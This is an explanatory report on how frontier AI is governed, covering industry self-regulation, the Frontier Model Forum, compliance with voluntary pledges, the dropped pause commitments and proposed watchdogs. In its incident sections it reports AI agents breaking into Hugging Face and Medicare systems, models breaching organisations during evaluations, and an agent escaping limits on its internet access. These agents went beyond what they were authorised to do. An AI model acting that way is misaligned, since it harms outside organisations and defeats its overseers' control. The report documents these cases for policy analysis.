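# Industry self-regulation and government regulation of frontier AI, and the place of civil society in design

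## What counts as self-regulation of frontier AI, and what counts as government regulation?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which write text and computer code and carry out long tasks for users. A small number of companies build them. Under self-regulation, those companies write and enforce their own safety rules, singly or jointly. Under government regulation, a public body with legal powers does some or all of that work. The choice between the two took its present form on 26 July 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In their joint announcement (Anthropic, 2023), the four companies wrote that safety standards and evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold) needed further work. They also planned to consult civil society on the Forum's design. Civil society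 means organisations that are neither companies nor governments, such as charities, unions, consumer groups and campaigners.

Since then California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, and the European Union has passed a wider AI Act that covers them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a second industry body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA (Stan 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Public and private rules now overlap, and some arrangements are hard to label as either.

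### Which models are "frontier" models

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms, on ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities, every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. The 2023 definition required a model to exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models then existing. Taken literally, that would have excluded a company whose model only matched its best rival's. The Forum deliberately loosened the definition to include more companies.

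A comparison of this kind works less well in a statute than in a group's membership rules, because a developer would have to finish a model and rank it against its rivals before knowing whether the law applied. Legislators have therefore used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while the model learns. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) attributes this choice to compute being easy to count and hard to fake. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would need about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 operations, or 1.2 × 10^25.

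That hypothetical model would fall just above the European line and far below the American one. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the provision of the AI Act that classifies general-purpose models, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "systemic risk", the EU's nearest equivalent to "frontier". The Commission can also designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. In a separate set of answers on the Act, the European Commission estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions. California's law, SB 53, sets its line ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. It reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September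 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also uses both tests. Its amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Fixed compute thresholds become outdated as training runs grow. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 operations, from 12 developers, as Rijo reports. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, and noted that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. The Commission can change the threshold, and California's Department of Technology must advise every year, starting by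 1 January 2027, on whether the state's definitions still fit. Thresholds may also leave out dangerous models. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks too. Compute is probably best used to decide which developers deserve attention, because it is a poor measure of how dangerous a given model is.

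### Why people outside the companies have a stake

The harms these laws address would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the developer. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as extortion without meaningful human supervision; or by evading the control of its developer or user. New York's legislators adopted the same definition and added that a loss in the value of equity does not count as damage. Both definitions cover development and storage as well as release, which matters because a model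 can do harm before it is released.

Economists call a cost of this sort an externality. A firm that weighs only its own losses will spend less on prevention than the people exposed to the danger would choose, and a firm in a race may spend less still. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has acknowledged the public's fear that competition between companies and countries might push safety aside. The statutory definitions are not evidence of how likely the catastrophes are, but smaller harms to bystanders have already happened. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* describes an AI agent (a system that plans and takes steps without human prompting) that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

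### The main actors

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that works on best practices, safety research and information sharing. Its member firms fund it and supply its board. The Forum's *Membership* lists the developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It does not list SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

The US government has a small testing and standards centre in its Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which by October 2026 had a longer name, abbreviated CAISSI. It evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities, as CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has roughly eight times its budget and also tests models before release. Both test models by agreement with the developers,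 and UK AISI is not a regulator. By contrast, the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act.

METR, a non-profit research organisation, is an independent evaluator that measures the length and complexity of tasks AI agents can complete. Such evaluators depend on the developers' goodwill because, as the Associated Press noted, the companies can limit their access and do without their evaluations.

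### Six tasks, and who performs them

Regulation involves several jobs, which different bodies can do. One is writing the rules, such as how capable a model may become at biology before extra safeguards apply. Others are testing models against those rules and deciding whether a given model may be released. A fourth is requiring developers to publish or report information about their models, because outsiders otherwise learn little about them. After an accident or a suspected breach, someone has to investigate, which requires documents, computer logs and access to staff. Finally, someone has to punish breaches with fines, expulsion or bans.

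Five arrangements divide these jobs differently. A single firm can adopt its own safety framework, a published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to the safeguards the firm will apply. Several firms can form an association and agree on common practices. A self-regulatory organisation enforces rules on its members, sometimes under a public regulator. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In co-regulation, the law sets the duty, and industry or private bodies work out or check the detail. The fifth arrangement is direct state regulation, as in American car safety, where a federal agency writes the national standards and crash-tests cars to see how well they protect the people inside.

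| Task | One firm's own policy | Industry association | Self-regulatory organisation under a public regulator | Co-regulation | Direct state regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | The firm | Member firms jointly | The organisation, with the regulator's approval | Law sets the duty; firms or private bodies supply detail | Legislature and regulator |
| Testing | The firm, or evaluators it invites | Each firm, perhaps with shared methods | The organisation, or testers it appoints | The firm, or private assessors whom the state recognises | The state, or the firm by the state's method |
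| Approving release | The firm | The firm | The organisation, if its rules require approval | Usually the firm; an assessor or the state if the law so provides | The state, where the law requires a licence; otherwise the firm |
| Requiring disclosure | Nobody; the firm chooses | Members, by agreement | The organisation and the regulator | The state | The state |
| Investigating | The firm | The association, so far as members allow | The organisation, with the regulator able to step in | The state, with help from private assessors | The state |
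| Punishing | Nobody outside the firm | The association, by expulsion at most | The organisation, by fine or ban; the regulator hears appeals | The state | The state and the courts |

Actual schemes mix these pure types. The bottom two rows are more useful than the top one for telling self-regulation from government regulation. Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own safety framework, as it would under self-regulation, but the law requires it to comply with that framework. In New York, the attorney general may seek a civil penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework. By the definitions above, this is co-regulation. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability with monitoring and enforcement.

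The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is self-regulation, although the government convened it. The pact is voluntary, each company hires its own auditor, and as of November the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance. Officials still meet the signatories to discuss the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a meeting in December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a first review by a committee of each board by 31 January 2027.

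SAFA is harder to classify because so much depends on who would oversee it. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States create a body, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. That same month, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* anticipated that the industry and the administration might converge on a FINRA-style regulator, and argued that its effectiveness would depend on design choices then being made. By September, according to Stan, the companies had moved from wanting federal oversight to planning a body of their own. FINRA's disciplinary power rests on a statute and on a regulator that can overrule it. Without a similar legal basis and oversight, SAFA would belong in the table's second column, even if its tests were good.

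Direct regulation doesn't require the government to carry out every regulatory task either. American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal standards and don't need a permit for each new model. Similarly, SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report before or when it releases a model, but leaves the decision to release to the developer.

### Substitute or complement

Debates over whether self-regulation can replace government regulation or only complement it tend to confuse two questions. The first is whether industry has the skill, money and access to do a given task. The second is whether law is still needed as a backstop once industry can do it.

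Developers have the models, the computing power and many of the specialists needed for testing, and Hassabis argued that industry money would be necessary to attract talent and pay for tests on a large scale. CAISI receives $10 million a year and in November 2026 had no permanent leader. On this evidence, industry is currently better equipped than the US government to test frontier models, though another Congress could change CAISI's budget. But even with flawless tests, a scheme without legal force would let developers dismiss the evaluators they hire and let companies avoid the scheme by never joining.

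In SB 53, California's legislators separated the question of who writes safety frameworks from the question of whether reporting is compulsory. They found that the major developers had already made publishing these frameworks an industry best practice, so industry could evidently write them. They also found that not every developer was reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public, so they made reporting compulsory. A state lawyer who can sue over a false safety claim, in turn, still needs somebody competent to recognise that it is false.

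Critics of the labs' plans object to different things. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for binding international rules in place of voluntary industry standards. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accepts that AI needs guardrails but has accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He objects to who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. A statute that copied the big labs' standards might partly satisfy Sanders, but it would not address Gomez's objection.

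### Two meanings of "design"

The 2023 announcement's promise to consult civil society "on the design of the Forum" was about the design of an institution. The same passage mentions a charter, governance and funding. Design in this sense covers matters such as who sits on a watchdog's board, who pays for it, what it publishes and who may bring it a complaint. "Design" can also refer to the design of the AI system itself, which covers which requests a model refuses, how it handles a contested moral or political question, and when it defers to the user.

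Consulting people on how a model should behave does not give them a say in how companies are overseen, or vice versa. A company could ask thousands of people how its chatbot should behave and still answer to a watchdog whose board it controls. A watchdog with patients, unions and consumer groups on its board might enforce every rule on dangerous capabilities while companies still chose their models' values in private. The people worth consulting may also differ. Experience of audits and conflicts of interest is valuable in setting up a watchdog, but patients' views on how a model should answer someone who describes frightening symptoms count even if they know nothing about audits.

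## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety promises?

AI companies have kept many of their safety promises, mainly those that were easy to keep and easy for outsiders to check. Their record is worse on promises to hold back models that are too dangerous, and several companies rewrote those promises in 2025 and 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies kept many of their other promises, because few of the pledges required them to publish evidence.

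### What the companies promised

Seven companies, including the four founders of the Frontier Model Forum, made the first large set of pledges at the White House in July 2023, agreeing to eight commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to have both staff and outsiders test their models for dangers before release, to share information about risks with one another and with governments, and to protect their unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run). They also promised to reward people who report flaws and to provide ways to recognise AI-generated sound and images. The remaining commitments were to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, to research harms to society, and to use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

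Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House created no mechanism to monitor these pledges. The July text also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could have kept its pledge without changing how it handled any existing product. The September text instead covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

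Sixteen companies went further at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, each pledging to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to the UK government, which announced the pledge with South Korea, each framework would state the thresholds at which the company would consider severe risks intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep the risk low enough, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies would set the thresholds themselves, with advice from their home governments where appropriate.

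Anthropic had already published a framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

The White House Accord of September 2026 is a one-page document with four points, none of which is a promise to stop. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. CNA reported that the signatories agreed on dates with officials on 3 December 2026, and readers can check the companies' conduct against those dates.

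| Point of the accord | What the companies agreed to do | By |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) and keep it from hacking other systems | Announce a process for putting the controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
| The same controls | Have minimum internal standards for them | 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
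| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives both sets of reports | "Aim to" hold a meeting that reviews compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Outsiders will be able to see whether a company names an auditor, but the audits go to the company's own board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not provide for a common auditor or a single testing method, so six auditors could reach verdicts that can't be compared. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

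In November 2026, Canada, France, four other countries and ten AI companies backed the Paris Call for AI safety and security. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news outlet, reported that the companies promised to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warnings, and shut down systems that go wrong. They also agreed to disclose their models' capabilities and risks and to follow common technical standards. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris Call and the accord, while Google and Meta signed only the accord. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has backed the Paris Call. It's still unclear how anyone would enforce it, and it's too early to judge compliance with either agreement.

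### How the companies scored

The 2023 commitments have been checked more systematically than any others. Wang and colleagues turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied these to 16 companies. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

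The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30, and Apple, the last to sign, met only four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. This doesn't prove that belonging to the Forum made them more careful, because its members include the largest frontier developers, which have more staff to write such documents. Some of the other signatories also largely do not develop models.

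Scores also varied widely between commitments. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which does not fit the individual scores.) They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero. Secrecy is a weak excuse for that result, since a reward scheme works only if people know about it. Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, but many passed automatically because they made no models of that type. The eight that did averaged 84%.

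The Seoul pledge is simpler to check, because it came with a deadline and required a document. The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, found that ten of the 16 original signatories had not publicly fulfilled the whole pledge by the February 2025 deadline. It gave six companies an F. The best grade was Anthropic's B-, and even the better frameworks had vague thresholds. These grades depend on one organisation's judgement of quality, but checking whether a framework exists requires no such judgement. By December 2025 four more companies had joined the pledge, making twenty, and twelve had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published no framework, among them the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai.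 Of the remaining two, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Publication also fulfils only the first half of the promise. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence up to 3 June, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies' safety practices on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, and three companies failed. No company scored above a D+ for its plans to keep control of far more capable AI. Several frameworks lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership could override the company's safety advisory group, and it was unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent.

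The institute is an advocacy organisation, and its index measures more than whether companies keep their promises. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether its people endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Panel members also chose how much weight to give each indicator, and their individual grades are confidential. A company could keep every promise and still get a poor grade because it had promised very little.

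| Company | Indicators met for the 2023 White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Has a framework under the Seoul pledge? (METR, December 2025; Future of Life Institute, June 2026) | Overall grade for safety practices, 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | C+ |
| Google | 77% | Yes | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | Yes | No grade |
| Amazon | 67% | Yes | No grade |
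| Meta | 67% | Yes | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | Yes | No grade |
| Inflection AI | 37% | No | No grade |
| xAI | Did not sign | Yes | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No | F |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | No | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | Did not sign | D- |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Did not sign | F |

Mistral and Z.ai were about sixteen months late when the institute stopped collecting evidence. This is the clearest kind of broken promise on record, and the pledge set no penalty for it.

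### What outsiders can tell from public documents

Public documents show whether a framework exists, when it appeared, and what a later edition left out. They are much weaker evidence of what staff did when a model reached a threshold. For example, the Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, but it based this on the company's own answer to a survey. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities, and the Forum announced in February 2026 that they had done so, but it did not say which firms had shared what.

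A low score is ambiguous too. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the 2023 signatories never agreed to publish proof, so a zero from Wang and colleagues means that they found no adequate public evidence, and the company may still have kept its promise in private. It may even have had a good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights, as a full description could help a thief. Still, at least one company had published something on each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have said more without much danger.

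High scores are also hard to interpret, because a company may have done the same things without any pledge. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they had a commercial reason to do anyway. The researchers also gave credit generously where the wording was vague. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. An auditor with access to internal records could answer some of these questions, but couldn't decide whether a company has done enough to "advance privacy" until somebody defines what that means.

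### How competition changed the promises

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version that dropped its pledge to pause training. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the old policy committed the company to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

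Anthropic makes the argument more fully in its new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. If one developer stops to work on safeguards while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The careful developer can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world may end up less safe than if that developer had kept going.

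This is a reasonable account of the incentives, and a lone pause might well achieve little. But Anthropic already had strong rivals when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to stop also matters only when stopping would hurt the company, because otherwise the company could stop without having promised to. If Anthropic is right about the incentives, this suggests that a rule on pausing has to bind all the leading developers at once. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested something similar, that no single company can slow down without regulators becoming involved.

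Anthropic offers mostly disclosure in place of the pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review, which may give outsiders better information than they had before. The company published four further versions of the policy between April and 8 July 2026, so anyone checking whether it kept a promise must first work out which version applied at the time.

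Ten months earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, determine that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. These are real limits, and outsiders could check whether OpenAI told the public. But OpenAI alone decides whether the other conditions are met, and its safeguards would depend partly on the conduct of its least careful rival.

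Google DeepMind and Meta have retreated as well. The Future of Life Institute found that all four companies had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own when a model approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. The Future of Life Institute also quoted a harsher charge from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's panel, that companies now plan to release systems even when this is demonstrably unsafe. OpenAI's clause, with its four conditions, does not go that far, but it lets the company decide that a rival's conduct has changed what counts as acceptable.

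At about the same time, leaders of these companies began to speak more favourably about slowing down. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that these statements were conditional on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping simultaneously on identical terms that others could verify. No company offered to go first, and none of the proposals specified what would trigger a pause or who would settle disputes about it.

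### The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents

The 2023 signatories had promised to share information about dangers with governments and with one another. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from the leading developers got into other organisations' computer systems, which tested in practice how quickly such information comes out.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. METR, which investigated the case independently, reported that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the evaluation joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI established only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI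 published the report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, published theirs the same day.

The Medicare case took longer to come out. In June an OpenAI agent accessed public and non-public files linked to an older data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The incident also affected other federal and state data repositories. iTnews, an Australian technology news outlet, dates the disclosure to late September, about three months later. The Australian government responded by proposing binding safety rules and a regulator to enforce them.

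Anthropic's disclosure came after a similar delay. On 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, the company disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest of which was in April.

A long gap between an event and its disclosure can mean that the company found out late or that it kept quiet. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's own chronology suggests that late detection explains at least the first week of the gap. The dates for the Medicare breach don't show which explanation is right. The difference affects the remedy, because a reporting deadline does nothing about incidents that a developer has failed to notice.

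OpenAI had also made no specific promise to give prompt notice, so it is hard to say that it broke one. It confirmed to the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. Google DeepMind states in its framework that it aims to inform authorities if a model poses a serious risk that safeguards have not reduced. Anthropic's procedures refer to the deadlines set by law. Among the American developers in the index, xAI had published nothing on the subject that the institute could find.

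The New York Times, whose report Duball summarises, found that OpenAI staff had raised worries about the security of the company's models months before the July attack, and that the company had ignored them. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives had pushed for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. These findings come from one newspaper. If they are right, people who wanted to move quickly overruled people who had noticed a problem, which is what safety frameworks exist to prevent.

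### The pauses of 2026

Both companies then slowed down, at some disadvantage to themselves. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

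OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in a training run got past limits on its internet access. This time the company announced a pause in all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised.

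These decisions are the best evidence that self-regulation can restrain a company when restraint is expensive. No law is known to have forced OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, and a company that cared only about release dates would have launched it. The decisions also weaken the argument Anthropic made in February, because two leading developers found that they could interrupt important work, at least for a few weeks, without waiting for an international agreement.

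But the summer pauses came after agents had broken into other organisations, whereas the Seoul pledge was meant to stop a dangerous model before it did harm. By the end of September, as Duball notes, OpenAI also faced a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. Fear of the courts and of new legislation may partly explain why it took steps described as voluntary. The companies also decided for themselves how long to pause and what counted as a sufficient repair. In September both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who would work inside the company and could in principle confirm that a pause had taken place.

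A company can more easily accept a short pause to fix a known fault than an open-ended one while competitors keep selling. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to an open-ended pause, and it may test the company's clause on competitors. If a rival released an equally unreliable model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI could keep withholding its own model, or it could invoke the clause, explain its decision publicly, and lower its requirements.

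## What would an industry-run AI watchdog do, and whom would it serve?

An industry-wide watchdog could hold competitors to the same rules at the same time, which no company's own policy can do. The existing industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, doesn't attempt this; it publishes guidance and passes warnings between its members, but it can't fine them or stop a release. SAFA, the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan, would write common standards and certify auditors, but it's still unclear what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Either way, the leading developers would get more predictable rules and probably more public trust. The public would benefit only if the tests were sound and failing one had consequences.

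### The Frontier Model Forum

The Forum falls under section 501(c)(6), the American tax category for trade associations and other business leagues. Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in May 2024. Because the member firms pay for the Forum and fill its board, a company and its competitors would decide whether to discipline that company.

Most of the Forum's output is written guidance. In 2024 and 2025 it published papers on how to design safety evaluations, what a safety framework should contain, how to set risk thresholds and how to use outside assessors. It has also produced a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The guidance gives newcomers and regulators a shared vocabulary, but it isn't binding. A paper that six competitors must all accept is also unlikely to recommend much more than the least willing of them already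 does.

In October 2023, the Forum and several philanthropic donors also set up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, mainly to help independent researchers develop better ways to test frontier models. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, receives about that much in a year.

The Forum's most useful work may be the information-sharing agreement that all its members signed in March 2025. The agreement covers exploitable flaws in models, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and new capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so an early warning can protect several companies' users. But the agreement is only between members. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026, does not belong to the Forum and had no claim to a warning under the agreement.

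Of the six regulatory tasks, the Forum does a weak version of rule-writing, helps others with testing, and arranges some disclosure among its members. It does not approve releases, and it has not publicly investigated or punished a member. It could presumably expel one, but that company would lose little beyond the warnings and some reputation, and could keep selling its models.

### What Demis Hassabis proposed

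The push for a stronger body followed a clash between the developers and the US government. In June 2026 the government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's most powerful models, days after their launch. According to TechCentral, a South African technology news outlet, researchers at Amazon had got around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was, but had to disable both models worldwide. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes how Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return without any established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first restricted its GPT-5.6 model to partners the government had vetted. The developers therefore had a commercial reason to want a watchdog with published rules, apart from any concern about safety.

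On 14 July Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which called on the United States to establish a standards body like FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory organisation. The federal government would oversee the body and industry would provide most of the money. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August and is now Google DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

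The body would first choose a set of benchmarks. Any model that scored above the body's thresholds would count as frontier-class, and the body would encourage its developer to publish technical details, maintain strong cybersecurity, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

The developer would then voluntarily share each new frontier model for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas like cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests that involved national security. "Up to" makes 30 days the maximum, so a developer could hand over its model two days before launch and still be taking part. Kahn (2026) described the period in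 *A FINRA for AI?* as at least 30 days, which would be a much stronger requirement.

At first the body would consult the developers when writing its tests and update them perhaps every quarter. Later it would write its tests independently and keep them secret from the developers, because a company that knows the questions can train a model to answer them without making it safer.

In the last stage, once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The requirement could apply to models from any country, including open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The body would also work with developers on serious flaws found after release and could coordinate a slowdown among them if the danger were great enough.

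Hassabis's essay is vaguer about who would be in charge. It provides for a board that "includes" independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, so a board of twelve with only two such members would qualify. Axios, which interviewed him, reported that he envisaged an independent majority, with winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. An independent majority would be a check on the companies, so the body's founding rules ought to require one.

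The plan quickly won support from people who rarely agree. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk thought it was a good starting point. Kahn reported that even David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes regulation, saw merit in the plan and preferred it to direct government regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a stronger regulator, a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could legally block unsafe models. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), all three lab leaders nevertheless agreed that outsiders should test frontier models before release and that some institution should be able to limit access to the most dangerous ones.

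Critics focused on the voluntary stage. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now directs research at the non-profit LawZero, understood the practical case for starting that way but wanted a precise plan for moving to compulsory rules and independent audits of companies' compliance. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, pointed out that comparable international bodies in banking and finance worked because non-compliance carried real penalties. He has also warned, according to TechCentral, that a process limited to the companies "solves the companies' problems" while letting governments appear to act.

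Bengio's point is more important because Hassabis did not say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory. The Council on Foreign Relations observed that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. A company that wanted to keep the scheme voluntary could therefore dispute the tests for years, often with reasonable arguments. A fixed date for the government to decide would make this harder.

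Industry funding creates a further problem. The Council on Foreign Relations compared it to the way companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them, an arrangement that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes that only neutral, non-industry funds pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, while AI companies pay for shared testing equipment that every evaluator could use. This looks workable because most of the expense that Hassabis wants industry to cover is for computing power and specialists to run large tests. Writing the definitions should cost much less, though someone would still have to provide the neutral money.

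### How the executive order stalled

The Trump administration was working on a similar idea when Hassabis published his. It had already abandoned one order that May, which would have given the government up to 90 days of access to the most powerful models before release, though the draft stated that it created no compulsory licence. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* describes reports that Sacks called the president to object on the day of the planned signing. Sacks worried that officials might later make the voluntary review mandatory. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, were surprised and unhappy, according to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*. Bessent feared that cyberattacks using AI could cause havoc in the banking system.

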